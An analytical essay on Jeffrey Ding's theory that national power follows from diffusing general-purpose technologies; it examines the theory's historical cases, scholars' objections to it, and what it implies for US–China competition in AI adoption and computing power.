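# Jeffrey Ding's theory of general-purpose technology diffusion and the US–China competition in AI

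## What does Jeffrey Ding's theory claim about technology and national power?

General-purpose technology (GPT) diffusion theory explains how technological revolutions change the economic ranking of the great powers. Jeffrey Ding argues that when some advanced economies outgrow others for decades after a burst of major inventions, the lead goes to the country that spreads a GPT most widely across its industries, and that who invented it matters much less. Scholars call one great power's overtaking of another a power transition, and Ding uses the term for overtaking in economic productivity. Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who also writes ChinAI, a newsletter on China's AI industry. He developed the argument of his 2021 Oxford doctorate into *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Princeton University Press, 2024), which won the 2025 Lepgold Prize for the best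 book in international relations.

Applied to the United States and China, the theory implies that which country trains the best AI model matters less than how widely each country's factories, hospitals and small firms use AI.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

A general-purpose technology (GPT, unrelated to OpenAI's models of that name) has room for continual improvement, has many uses across many industries, and prompts complementary inventions elsewhere. Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, the Oxford thesis behind the book, takes these criteria from economists who study long-run growth. A screw is not a GPT because it does only one job, fastening things together, even though nearly every industry uses it. Room for improvement is more an observed pattern than a logical requirement, since a GPT could in principle be fully developed when it first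 appears. On a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a trade-policy think tank in Brussels, Ding said that the potential users of a GPT are essentially all the sectors of the economy, and that this separates AI from electric vehicles or quantum technology.

Electricity is the standard example, and its history shows why the gains take so long. The first dynamo practical for industry appeared in the 1870s, but American manufacturing productivity did not get its large boost until the 1920s, and other industrial countries waited longer. In the old plants, one central steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners gained little by replacing that engine with an electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts. The big savings came when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the plant to suit. That also required steam turbines, which let utilities generate power centrally, and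 workers who understood the equipment.

Ding argues that being first to a breakthrough gives a country only a short lead, because firms in other advanced economies can imitate or license it fairly quickly. Reorganising the economy around it takes decades, and countries differ a lot in how well they manage this. He cites figures from the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor that fit this argument. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884, and their first three-phase alternating-current systems between 1891 and 1899. Yet by 1900 the United States had ten times as many miles of electric tramway as Germany, the runner-up, and by 1913 it had more than twice Germany's alternating-current generating capacity. The United States had a larger population, which explains some of the gap in these national totals, but far less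 than a tenfold difference.

### The rival account: leading sectors

Most international relations scholars who have written on the subject give a different explanation from Ding's. Leading-sector theory holds that a country gains economic leadership by monopolising innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. The economic historian Walt Rostow's list of such industries begins with cotton textiles, followed by railways and iron, then steel, chemicals and electricity, and finally cars. Robert Gilpin, and later George Modelski and William Thompson, based their accounts of world leadership on the same idea.

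Leading-sector theory draws on the product cycle, which the economist Raymond Vernon devised to explain patterns of trade. A firm introduces a new product and sells it at home, then exports it once the home market is full. Eventually foreign firms learn to make the product too, and the inventor's monopoly profits disappear. Leading-sector theorists apply this cycle to whole countries. They argue that a nation that monopolizes a new industry grows faster than its rivals until they catch up. In Modelski and Thompson's account, one economy "literally dominates the leading sector during its phase of high growth".

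There is a reasonable case for this. Monopoly profits are real, new industries cluster in particular places, and Thompson correlated the output of leading sectors with changes in the growth rates of the leading economies. Ding objects that such correlations don't explain how leading sectors change growth rates, and he proposes a mechanism that differs on four points.

| | Leading-sector theory | GPT diffusion theory |
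|---|---|---|
| When the largest gains come | Early, while the new industry is growing fast | Late, often decades after the first commercial use |
| What gives a country its edge | Inventing first and holding a monopoly | Adopting more widely than rivals do |
| Which industries grow | A few new ones | Many, old ones included |
| Which institutions matter most | Those that deepen expertise, such as basic research | Those that widen it, such as engineering education |

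Ding argues that the largest gains from a leading sector come early, while those from a general-purpose technology (GPT) come late. He illustrates the leading-sector pattern with an image from Abraham Newman and John Zysman, who compare it to money scattered on the ground: people pick up the large bills first, and only small change remains. He compares growth from a GPT to planting seeds, which yield little for a long time before producing most of their value.

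Both accounts can be true of the same technology for a time. Scholars list electricity as both a leading sector and a GPT, and a country could profit from exporting electrical equipment in one decade and fall behind in productivity three decades later. Inventing a technology may also help a country adopt it. Ding cites patent studies in which knowledge about GPTs spreads mostly within a region. He also cites the historians Robert Fox and Anna Guagnini, who argue that countries whose firms led in electrical invention found it easier to adopt electric power at scale.

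Ding's theory and the leading-sector theory disagree about what ultimately decides which economy is the most productive, and often about which technologies to watch. Cotton textiles and cars were enormous industries without general-purpose uses. Machine tools, which Ding counts as a GPT, were neither a new industry in the mid-nineteenth century nor close to the largest in any major economy. When one country leads in both inventing and adopting technologies, its success doesn't show which theory is right. A good test needs a country that led in one and lagged in the other, which is why Japan's stalled challenge to the United States is so important to the book's argument.

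### Why ordinary engineers matter

Ding argues that wide adoption of a general-purpose technology (GPT) decides which countries gain power. He attributes some countries' greater success at adoption to what he calls GPT skill infrastructure, the education, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a GPT. Secure property rights can't explain the differences among advanced economies, since all of them have such rights.

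In Ding's theory, most of the work of adapting a technology has to happen inside the industries that use it. A dynamo maker doesn't know how a flour mill or a print shop should rearrange its work, and it couldn't send staff to every mill in the country if it did. The people who adapt the technology need to know it well enough to modify and repair it, and their knowledge has to be as useful in the mill as in the print shop. A research scientist's training is often too remote from the work in either, and what a mechanic learns at one firm may be of little use at the next. During the First Industrial Revolution, by Ding's account, a shortage of British mechanical talent was the main thing that kept France from absorbing new machinery.

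A new engineering discipline helps a general-purpose technology spread by turning scattered workshop know-how into courses and common methods, which graduates can take to any employer and employers can rely on when they hire. Germany, for example, had excellent chemists, and its firms controlled 90 per cent of the world's synthetic dye production by 1914. The United States was weaker in chemical invention but was the first to establish chemical engineering as a discipline. Ding argues that it eventually benefited most from advances in chemistry, though only after the First World War.

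Ding argues that adoption depends on other institutions as well as engineers. Bodies that set industry standards, for example, carry information between the makers of a technology and its users, and he treats skill infrastructure partly as an indicator of how well such institutions work. That is sensible, but it makes the causal claim harder to test. If countries with good engineering schools also tend to have good standards bodies, a link between engineers and adoption doesn't show whether the engineers or the standards bodies caused the adoption.

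### What the theory leaves out

The theory is about productivity leadership among great powers, which Ding defines as economies that are both large and efficient. Switzerland has a higher output per head than the United States, and Australia led the world in output per hour of labour before the First World War, but the theory excludes both because their economies are too small. The theory also does not try to explain why poor countries stay poor. Ding's argument covers the first step of a sequence described by the historian Paul Kennedy, in which technological change and unequal growth first shift the economic balance, and this gradually shifts the political and military balance.

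In testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ding (2023) granted that a focus on innovation may be right where the concern is prestige, control over global supply chains or military power. Much of the industry-centred worry about China is about these issues. The technology-policy think tank ITIF, for example, warns in *Without Fundamental Policy Change US Risks Losing Techno-Economic-Trade War With China* (2026) that China will soon overtake the United States in a broad range of "national power industries", and much of its concern is with dependence and military strength. A reader could accept GPT diffusion theory and still share that concern. But Ding's concession on military power is limited. In an article he summarises in *Research*, his list of publications, he and Allan Dafoe argue that GPTs change warfare broadly and after a delay, and that they favour militaries that can draw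 on a strong industrial base in the technology.

David Kang of the University of Southern California objects to Ding's definition of a great power in a roundtable on the book, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Kang thinks the size of the economy is what counts, and notes that China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per head to have an equally large economy. Ding replies that he measures size and efficiency together because a state with a very large population must spend much of its output on welfare and domestic security. That is a fair defence of the measure, but a China with half of America's output per head would have an economy twice as large as America's, and it would be strange to say that no power transition had taken place.

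### Objections to how the theory is built

Daniel Drezner of Tufts University finds the historical argument persuasive but doubts that anyone can tell in advance which technologies are general-purpose. Without that ability, Drezner writes, the contrast between GPTs and leading sectors is "a distinction without a difference". Different technologies call for different institutions, so a country can't just build good institutions and wait. If green technology turned out to spread more widely than AI, a country that had trained AI engineers would have prepared for the wrong technology.

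Ding replies that researchers have ways to spot GPTs early, and cites Sergio Petralia's work with patents. Petralia gathers the patents that use vocabulary related to a technology and counts how many different technological classes they fall into. The more classes, the more general-purpose the technology. This gets Ding part of the way. An analyst can run the count before any productivity boost arrives, which is roughly what Drezner wanted. But the count measures how widely inventors work with a technology, and the theory is about how widely ordinary firms use it. A technology could score well and then prove too expensive or too awkward for most of them. (For AI the objection has less force than for green technology, because AI already has uses across so many industries.)

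Hindsight is also a problem for the historical evidence. For the First Industrial Revolution alone, Ding considers iron, the steam engine and the factory system as candidate general-purpose technologies, and the thesis then relies mainly on iron. Someone who already knows that Britain came out ahead has some freedom to choose the candidate that fits the theory.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, raise a similar worry about institutions. They want to know in advance what makes skill infrastructure effective, whereas the book tends to infer this from the outcome. In the roundtable, Ding concedes that he doesn't specify this. He says skill infrastructure has changed from mechanics' institutes that held night lectures to university degrees in computer science, but still serves to broaden and systematise the engineering knowledge that a general-purpose technology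 needs.

Ding's theory can't fail if skill infrastructure means whatever widens the pool of engineers, and a country's success in spreading a technology is the evidence that its pool was wide. To make the theory testable, a researcher can count engineering graduates or training places before productivity diverges, then see whether the countries with more of them pull ahead. Ding does some of this in a statistical chapter on software engineering skills and computerisation. Even in this form, the theory doesn't show which kind of school a government should build.

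Drezner also complains that the theory leaves out politics. Nobody in it makes a choice or faces a trade-off, although the spread of a technology creates winners and losers, and losers resist. Wei and Solingen give the example of efforts by the Trump administration and Congress to block renewable energy. Ding suggests that the benefits of diffusion policy are spread across many firms and workers, whereas support for a single industry benefits a compact group, which presumably lobbies harder for it. That is plausible and would explain why governments everywhere neglect diffusion, but it does little to explain why some neglect it less than others. Ding also suggests that decentralised science and education systems may respond faster when the demand for skills changes. This could explain differences between countries, though he offers it only as something to explore. But Drezner argued in 2001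 that decentralised government helps a country to lead in leading sectors, so even if Ding is right, this won't help anyone choose between his theory and the leading-sector theory.

Wei and Solingen also think the book pays too little attention to the world outside each country's borders. A country may depend on foreign platforms, standards or components, and a rival may be able to cut off its access to them. Ding's reply doesn't address this, and it looks like a real gap, because a country with plenty of engineers could still fail to spread a technology if it can't buy a part the technology needs.

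Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asks what counts as successful uptake and who decides. He retells a Russian story in which a team of smiths, eager to outdo the English, fit tiny horseshoes to a mechanical steel flea. The workmanship is astonishing, but the flea can no longer dance. Ding does say in the thesis that diffusion means successful use of a technology, not just widespread adoption. But successful use is much harder to observe, and a survey of how many firms have bought a technology can't measure it.

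## Do the three industrial revolutions bear the theory out?

Ding tests the theory on three periods. Britain took the lead in productivity between 1780 and 1840, and the United States took it from Britain between 1870 and 1914. In the third period, from 1960 to 2000, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it didn't. For each period, Ding lists the technologies that might have mattered, works out what GPT diffusion theory and leading-sector theory each imply about them, and compares this with historians' findings. He checks each point on which the theories differ: when the gains came, whether the winner led in inventing or in adopting, how many industries grew, and how broad the winner's supply of engineers was.

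Ding states the two theories' implications so that they conflict. In the American case, for example, leading-sector theory implies that electrical equipment, chemicals, cars or steel contributed a lot to the American lead before 1914. GPT diffusion theory implies that electricity and industrial chemistry arrived too late for that, and that an older technology contributed most. He also chose periods that other scholars had already explained through leading sectors, so he is testing the rival theory on cases where some scholars expected it to do well.

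### Britain, 1780–1840

Cotton textiles are the obvious candidate for a leading sector, since the industry was new, fast-growing and largely British. Ding objects that the timing doesn't fit. Cotton's growth slowed from the 1780s, but Britain moved clearly ahead of its rivals in the early nineteenth century, around when iron machinery was spreading through other industries.

This counts against the version of leading-sector theory in which an industry stimulates the economy most while it is growing fastest, but it doesn't rule out a large role for cotton. An industry's contribution to national growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth rate. For example, a hypothetical industry that makes up 1 per cent of the economy and grows by 10 per cent a year adds 0.1 percentage points to national growth. If it later makes up 8 per cent and grows by 5 per cent, it adds 0.4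 points. Cotton's contribution could therefore have risen each decade even as its own growth slowed.

The comparison with France is better evidence for Ding, because France had better elite technical schools than Britain and still fell behind. Sharma and Goswami (2025), in *Diffusion, innovation and the tech-politics underlying power transitions*, a review of the book, write that in Ding's account France trained excellent engineers but did little to spread technical knowledge beyond them. Britain had flexible apprenticeships and local institutes that taught mechanics, and its mechanics could get technical publications more easily.

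The book also uses a database of 759 British engineers and mechanics compiled by the economic historians Ralf Meisenzahl and Joel Mokyr. About two-thirds of those in mechanical fields shared their knowledge or joined technical societies, compared with fewer than a tenth of those in textiles. So knowledge about machines did circulate in the way the theory requires, but the database covers only people who worked in Britain, so it can't show that French mechanics shared less. The difference between the two fields may also come from the trades themselves, because a machine builder who publishes a good design may win customers in several industries, while a cotton spinner who does so mostly helps competitors.

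Economic historians also disagree about how broad British growth was. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that productivity growth came mainly from a small group of modernising industries, notably cotton. Peter Temin used trade figures to argue in reply that Britain had become more competitive in a wide range of manufactures. Ding's account requires growth closer to the broad pattern Temin described, but the estimates in dispute cover a period with poor statistics.

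### The United States, 1870–1914

Leading-sector theory should fit the American case, because the 1870s and 1880s produced new electrical, chemical and steel industries, and new economic powers rose soon afterwards. Sharma and Goswami cite the book's figures for total output, which grew by a factor of 5.3 in the United States between 1870 and 1913 and 2.2 in Britain. Faster American population growth explains part of the difference, but the United States had also passed Britain in output per head by about 1900.

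The most impressive of the new industries was synthetic dyes, which Germany dominated. World production rose by more than 4,000 per cent between 1876 and 1913, when Germany made about 140,000 tons. The United States had seven dyemakers in 1914, and Du Pont, later one of the largest American chemical companies, opened its first industrial research laboratory only in 1902. Germany's near-monopoly in a new science-based industry was not enough to make it the economic leader. Ding finds that Germany narrowed the gap with Britain considerably but did not surpass it in productive efficiency, while the United States did.

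Most of the period's other famous inventions came too late to explain the American lead. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the horsepower in American factories in 1899, and 25 per cent in 1909. There were only 8,000 cars in the whole country in 1900, and Henry Ford installed his moving assembly line in 1913. Petralia, whose patent counts Ding also uses to identify GPTs, compared American counties and found that electrical technology had no significant effect on their growth before 1914. (Here too he counted patents, not use.)

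Ding instead credits machine tools and what contemporaries called the American system of manufactures. Factories passed each part through a sequence of machine tools, each built for one operation, which made the parts interchangeable. National armouries used crude versions of these tools early in the nineteenth century. Independent machine makers appeared between 1840 and 1880, as did the turret lathe (1845), the universal milling machine (1861) and the automatic lathe (1870). Unlike British firms, American firms used machine tools in almost every branch of manufacturing, although they did not make the world's most advanced machinery.

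The lag looks about right for a general-purpose technology. Specialised machine tools developed in the 1830s and 1840s and, on Ding's account, had their largest effect some decades later, much as electricity did. The book also cites an estimate that the "great inventions", such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, supplied only 29 per cent of American growth in total factor productivity (TFP, the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain) between 1899 and 1909. Most of the growth therefore came from other sources, which is consistent with a broad process but doesn't show that machine tools were the cause. The estimate also covers only the last part of the period.

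Sharma and Goswami attribute the American surge to the spread of electricity, and note that by 1912 the United States generated twice as much electricity per head as Germany and five times as much as Britain. Ding argues nearly the opposite, since his argument requires electricity to have been unimportant before 1914. The mistake is easy to make because the theory allows several candidate GPTs in each period and only some of them fit the dates. Steel is also a difficulty for Ding, because it is a leading sector and he grants that its timing matches the American rise. He therefore has to argue that no country monopolised innovation in steel and that a few industries did not dominate American productivity growth.

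The United States had 6 engineering schools in 1862 and 126 in 1917. Land-grant colleges (which states founded with federal land), technical high schools and machine-tool associations also gave more people the skills to set up and adapt machinery. But the order of events is awkward for the theory. Most of the people who developed and spread the early machine tools must have learned in armouries and workshops, since there were still only six engineering schools in 1862. The schools may have sped up a process already well under way, or they may have opened because manufacturers were already asking for engineers.

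Chemistry gives Ding a clearer contrast between inventing and applying. German industrial chemists worked on a wide variety of separate products. In the 1920s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology organised its teaching around "unit operations", the steps (such as distilling or filtering) that chemical processes in different industries have in common. An engineer who had learned those steps could work in oil refining, glass, food or metals. But this came after the United States had overtaken Britain, so it can't help explain why that happened. America's later success in chemistry also has a competing explanation, which is that the government seized German chemical patents during the First World War and American firms then got licences to use them.

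A more serious problem comes from Stephen Broadberry, an economic historian whose productivity figures Ding cites. In 1998, Broadberry compared the two economies sector by sector and found that American manufacturing workers already produced roughly twice as much as British ones in 1870, and that this ratio changed little afterwards. The United States overtook Britain in the economy as a whole mostly by moving workers out of farming and improving its services. If that is right, machine tools may explain why American factories were already ahead, but they don't explain why the United States overtook Britain when it did. Ding could answer that manufacturing methods had effects well beyond the factory, for example in farm machinery or railways. He would then need to trace those effects, since the timing is central to his case.

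### Japan, 1960–2000

Japan was better at inventing new technologies than at adopting them. Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and in parts of the semiconductor industry, and Ding's thesis shows Japan's leading sectors growing faster than their American counterparts from 1960 to 1990. According to leading-sector theory, Japan should have taken the lead in productivity. Instead, its total factor productivity growth fell from 2.4 per cent a year in 1983–91 to 0.2 per cent in the 1990s, and Japan stopped catching up with the United States.

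Ding's candidate GPT for the period is computerisation, in which the United States was ahead of Japan by a margin that widened in the 1990s. The gap was mainly in industries that use computers rather than those that make them. Victor Seow, in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, emphasises services, which Japanese computerisation never changed deeply enough to raise productivity across the economy. Since services make up most of a rich economy, a country can make excellent memory chips and gain little overall if its shops, banks and offices go on working as before.

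Ding traces this gap to education. The United States made computer science a separate degree subject and trained a wide base of software engineers, while Japan had too few people with those skills. An engineer trained to design chips can do little to help an insurance company reorganise its claims department around computers.

Wei and Solingen think, with good reason, that the Japanese case supports the theory most strongly. A critic could argue that in the British and American cases, an early monopoly caused both the wide diffusion of technology and the country's rise, since countries with such a monopoly also tend to spread technology widely. But Japan had the early lead without the wide diffusion, and it did not overtake the United States.

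The Japanese slump also has other explanations. Share and property prices crashed at the start of the 1990s, and many economists blame the stagnation on banks that kept lending to firms which would otherwise have failed. This fits the pattern of the slowdown fairly well. Slow computerisation can explain why Japan missed the American acceleration of the second half of the 1990s. It explains much less well why Japan's own TFP growth fell from 2.4 per cent to almost nothing within a few years, because Japanese firms didn't become worse at using computers in 1991. Ding's theory probably explains part of the gap between the two countries, and the crash explains a good deal of the rest.

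A defender of leading-sector theory could also say that Japan led in the wrong sectors. By the 1990s American firms controlled the standards for personal computers through Microsoft's Windows and Intel's processors, an arrangement scholars call "Wintelism". On this view, the United States led in both invention and adoption, so the case would fit both theories. Ding considers this possibility in the thesis. The defense saves leading-sector theory, but only by choosing the important sector after the result is known. In the 1980s, many people who used the theory pointed to Japan's strengths.

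Sharma and Goswami raise another rival explanation, that states adopt new technology when they feel threatened. Ding rejects it because both countries faced threats. Japan had tensions in East Asia and the oil crises, and the United States had the Cold War. The reviewers object that the threats differed in scale, since the United States was in a worldwide contest with the Soviet Union and Japan's dangers were regional. They are right that the book dismisses this explanation too quickly, but it would take more evidence to show that the Soviet threat put computers into American offices and shops, where most of the productivity gap arose.

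### Was Japan ever large enough to overtake?

David Kang objects that there was never much to explain about Japan's failure to overtake the United States. He puts Japan's population in the 1990s at about a third of America's, so the average Japanese would have had to produce three times as much as the average American for the two economies to be equal in size. Ding replies that Japan's population was about half of America's and that its challenge was real, since in the first half of the 1990s its total output reached 71 per cent of the American level and its output per head peaked at around 85 per cent.

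Japan's economy can't have been 71 per cent as large as America's if its output per head was 85 per cent of America's on the same measure. Japan had half of America's population, so its economy would have been only about 43 per cent as large. The 71 per cent figure probably uses market exchange rates, at a time when the yen was very strong, while the 85 per cent figure corrects for Japan's high prices. On the corrected measure, Japan's economy never came close to the size of America's, although its output per head did approach the American level.

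The same problem affects the comparison with China. Ding says that China still has further to go than Japan did at its peak, because its economy is about 65 per cent as large as America's and the gap in efficiency is wider. He is clearly right about efficiency, since China has four times America's population and so produces only about 16 per cent as much per head. But the 65 per cent again depends on exchange rates, and if we correct for China's lower prices, its economy is already larger than America's. Kang adds that, according to the book itself, TFP accounted for 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007, which suggests to him that China can keep closing the gap. Kang therefore has the stronger argument about size, and Ding about efficiency. Japan remains a fair test of Ding's theory, which is about productivity leadership, but Japan is a poor guide to whether a country as populous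 as China could become the larger power while staying less efficient.

Kang's other explanation is that Japan was unwilling to reform. Its economy grew by just under 1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019, and Kang calculates that growth of 3 per cent would have made it almost twice as large by 2019. He sees a sign of complacency in the number of Japanese students in the United States, which fell from 46,497 in 2000 to 13,959 in 2023, but that fall came after the stagnation began and could easily be one of its effects. Kang's explanation still deserves more attention than Ding's reply gives it, because unwillingness to reform may also have slowed the spread of computers. A country that won't reform its universities or open protected service industries to competition will probably be slow to computerise them too.

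### Software skills and computers in other countries

The book adds a statistical test that was not in the 2021 thesis. Ding tests whether countries with better software-engineering skill infrastructure also computerised more, and he includes countries beyond the great powers. Wei and Solingen describe the test as a check on whether the theory applies generally, and the historical cases as showing how the process works. Drezner criticises much of the book but accepts that its quantitative evidence strengthens the case against leading-sector accounts.

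A wider sample helps because factors particular to one country, such as Japan's banks or America's farmland, can't explain a pattern across many. But it covers only the first step of the argument, from skills to the spread of a technology. The claims that wider use then produces a lasting lead in productivity, and that this lead changes the ranking of the great powers, still depend on the three historical cases.

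Cause and effect are also hard to separate with national data. Richer countries can afford more computers and more university departments. Once firms have bought computers, they want programmers, and universities respond by training more. Researchers can reduce both problems by controlling for income and comparing skills in one year with computer use several years later. The most convincing evidence would come from an event that changed the supply of engineers for reasons unrelated to industry's demand for them, such as a reform that opened new departments in some regions but not others.

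### How much can three cases show?

Ding chose the British and American cases because both the supposed cause and the outcome were clearly present. This is a sensible way to study how a process works, and it lets him check dates and industries in more detail than any large dataset would allow, but it is a weaker way to find out how often the process occurs. The cases are also less independent than they look, because the United States wins two of the three. Any lasting economic advantage it had, such as its huge home market, natural resources or ability to attract immigrants, would fit both results about as well as engineering education does.

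Ding does consider one broad alternative of this kind, the "varieties of capitalism" theory, which contrasts economies that rely on markets with those that rely more on coordination between firms, banks and unions. The theory would explain why the United States did better than Germany and Japan, both usually classed as coordinated economies. But Britain is a market economy too, and it lost its lead to the United States, so the type of capitalism can't be the whole explanation.

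The three cases are stronger evidence against leading-sector theory than they are for Ding's own. Germany dominated the new dye industry and Japan electronics, but neither became the most productive great power. The cases don't test GPT diffusion theory in the same way, because none includes a great power that spread a new GPT more widely than its rivals and still failed to pull ahead. If historians looked for such a country and couldn't find one, that would support the theory much more strongly than another case in which the winner had good engineers.

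## Is China slow to spread new technology, and does that hold for AI?

Ding bases his claim about China on *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), a separate study from his three historical cases. The study distinguishes two abilities that most assessments of China treat as one. Innovation capacity is a country's ability to introduce new technologies first, and diffusion capacity is its ability to spread technologies through its own economy, wherever they came from. A country has a diffusion deficit when its diffusion capacity lags well behind its innovation capacity. The United States had the reverse, a diffusion surplus, in the late nineteenth century. Ding argues that China has a diffusion deficit, and that people who judge it by its patents, papers and research spending therefore overestimate how long its rise will last.

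The two abilities usually go together. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, his testimony to a congressional commission on China, Ding (2023) cited two findings to show why diffusion still deserves separate attention. The first was that measures of how widely information about new products was circulating tracked later productivity better than research spending and patenting did. The second was an estimate that 93 per cent of TFP growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. The 93 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most rich countries are small, and a small country will import nearly all its ideas however inventive it is. The share for the United States or China is probably much lower.

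### The Soviet precedent

Ding's example of a diffusion deficit is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. After it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, many American observers expected it to become a technological giant. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its output on research than any other country, and American policymakers worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. Ding's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) cites a comparison of nine fields of technology that ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering new methods and worst at getting them into wide use.

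Steel is a good example of the pattern. In continuous casting, a mill turns molten steel directly into slabs instead of making ingots that it has to reheat and roll. The Soviet Union began using the method early, but in 1980 it made only 10.7 per cent of its steel that way, compared with 59 per cent in Japan.

The Soviet case shows that a country can invent well and adopt badly, but it's a doubtful guide to China. Soviet managers had output targets to meet and no competitors, so stopping a working plant to install something better was mostly a risk to them. Chinese firms compete fiercely. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how China's subsidies go to whole industries and set firms against one another, and notes that total profits in electric vehicles fell by 33 per cent between 2017 and 2024. A firm under that pressure has a strong reason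 to adopt a method that cuts its costs, although it may not have the money to do so.

### How Ding measured China's deficit

Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on many indicators. He used his judgement to sort these into innovation and diffusion groups. For example, he put the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms under innovation, and the strength of links between businesses and universities under diffusion. He then averaged each country's ranks within each group, so a lower average is better.

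| Average rank, 2020 | Innovation | Diffusion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| Gap between them | 1.9 | 20.3 | 18.4 |

China drops 33 places, but the United States drops 15 on the same measure, so some of China's fall must come from the indicators. The finding therefore rests on the 18-place difference between the two drops. Since the two countries are almost level on innovation, this is nearly the same as saying that China ranks 20 places behind the United States on diffusion.

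Size probably explains part of both drops. A country of 1.4 billion people is likely to have three excellent universities and three firms with huge research budgets even if the rest are mediocre, whereas indicators of diffusion tend to describe the typical firm or person. China is also much poorer than the United States, and firms in poorer countries generally use less technology. It would be more informative to compare China with other large middle-income countries, such as Brazil or Mexico. Against them an average rank of 47 might look rather good, since something like 60 or 70 countries have a higher income per head. (This doesn't help China's claim to future leadership, because in Ding's theory the lead goes to whoever spreads a technology furthest, and doing well for one's income isn't enough.)

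Averaging ranks can also exaggerate small differences. If a country slips from 20th to 120th on one of ten indicators, its average rank worsens by ten places, even if the countries in between have nearly identical scores. A deficit can widen even when a country improves at both innovation and diffusion. If it climbs from 40th to 10th on innovation and from 60th to 45th on diffusion, its deficit grows from 20 places to 35. For GPT diffusion theory, the important questions are how good China is at diffusion and whether it is improving, while the size of the deficit matters mainly to someone who would otherwise judge China by its patents.

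Victor Seow's question about what counts as successful uptake applies here too. A link between a university and a firm may help a technology spread, but it isn't evidence that anyone has put the technology to good use.

China has since risen in the overall index, from 14th in 2020 to 10th in 2025. But that rank combines innovation and diffusion, so it can't show whether the deficit has narrowed.

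### Robots, software and the cloud

Ding has more direct evidence about digital technology. In the testimony he said that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software, and that mobile payments and high-speed rail were exceptions. He also cited an index of access to digital technology on which China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. But that ranking dates from 2017, and his sources on business software and robots date from 2019 and 2020. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay gave the same ranking in 2024 as though it were current.

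The description of China as slow to spread new technology no longer fits factory robots. CSIS counts 2,027,200 of them in China in 2024 and 393,700 in the United States. China has about five times as many in total, but only about a quarter more per person. Its lead is smaller still per factory worker, and may disappear, because factories employ a larger share of the Chinese workforce. Even so, this hardly looks like slow adoption. Robot adoption is weak evidence about AI, however, since most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed.

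The American lead in cloud computing seems to have lasted, which matters for AI because many firms use AI models through a cloud provider. CSIS refers to China's "relatively low rate of cloud adoption". It also reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world market, but this is weaker evidence because it shows who sells cloud services, not who uses them.

### Does China have enough AI engineers?

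Ding suggests that China might spread technology slowly because of state favouritism, weak links between universities and firms, and a shortage of skilled people. In his testimony, he concentrates on education. China's government meets its targets for research spending more consistently than its targets for education. In 2018 it spent a smaller share of national income on education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, while far outspending all of them on research. One explanation he mentions is that education policy takes longer to produce visible results.

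For AI, Ding counted the universities that employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020–21 the United States had 159 and China had 29. This is a strange measure for a theory in which ordinary engineers matter more than research scientists. Ding intends it as a minimum standard for teaching, but a university can teach applied machine learning well without publishing, and the count doesn't reflect how many students each university has.

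Ding has better evidence in a 2019 study by Prashant Loyalka and colleagues, who tested final-year computer science students in four countries. The Americans did much better on average than the Chinese, and the skills of average graduates are close to what the theory is about. Ding also notes that between 2015 and 2019, researchers at American universities and firms wrote more than twice as many AI papers together as their Chinese counterparts. Xinhua, China's state news agency, listed weak links between universities and firms as one of five weaknesses in the country's AI talent.

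All these figures date from before most students on China's new AI degrees had graduated. The education ministry approved an AI major in 2018, so the first graduates of a four-year course would have finished in about 2023, and Ding said at the time that it was too early to judge the results. By May 2026, JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) listed a "deep bench of AI engineering talent" among China's strengths. A bank's general assessment can't replace a new count of engineers, but it suggests that the 2020–21 figure of 29 universities is a poor guide to the present.

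### The gaps in models and computing power

Ding also thought that China was behind in AI innovation. In 2023 he, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the investor Jenny Xiao wrote an essay disputing the belief that China was about to overtake the United States in AI. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an episode of the podcast The New Bazaar, he said the essay had shown that China was "still very much a fast follower".

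That is still a fair description, but China now follows closely. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity. Raschka's comparison leaves out the stronger models that leading American labs have not released, so the full gap is probably larger than three months.

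The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

Under Ding's theory, a lag of a few months in models should hardly matter. The gap in computing power could matter a lot, because a country needs chips both to train models and to run them for every firm and hospital that wants to use AI. A shortage could slow the spread of AI in China even if Chinese models were as good as American ones. The Chinese lab DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's chips already handle substantial traffic for one of its models, so the shortage isn't preventing wide use, though it may make AI slower or more expensive.

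American firms also use Chinese models. Airbnb, for instance, relies on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. CSIS thinks this complicates comparisons of diffusion capacity, because part of America's success in adoption depends on Chinese technology. Under Ding's definition this isn't a problem, because diffusion capacity includes making good use of what other countries invent.

### Which country uses AI more?

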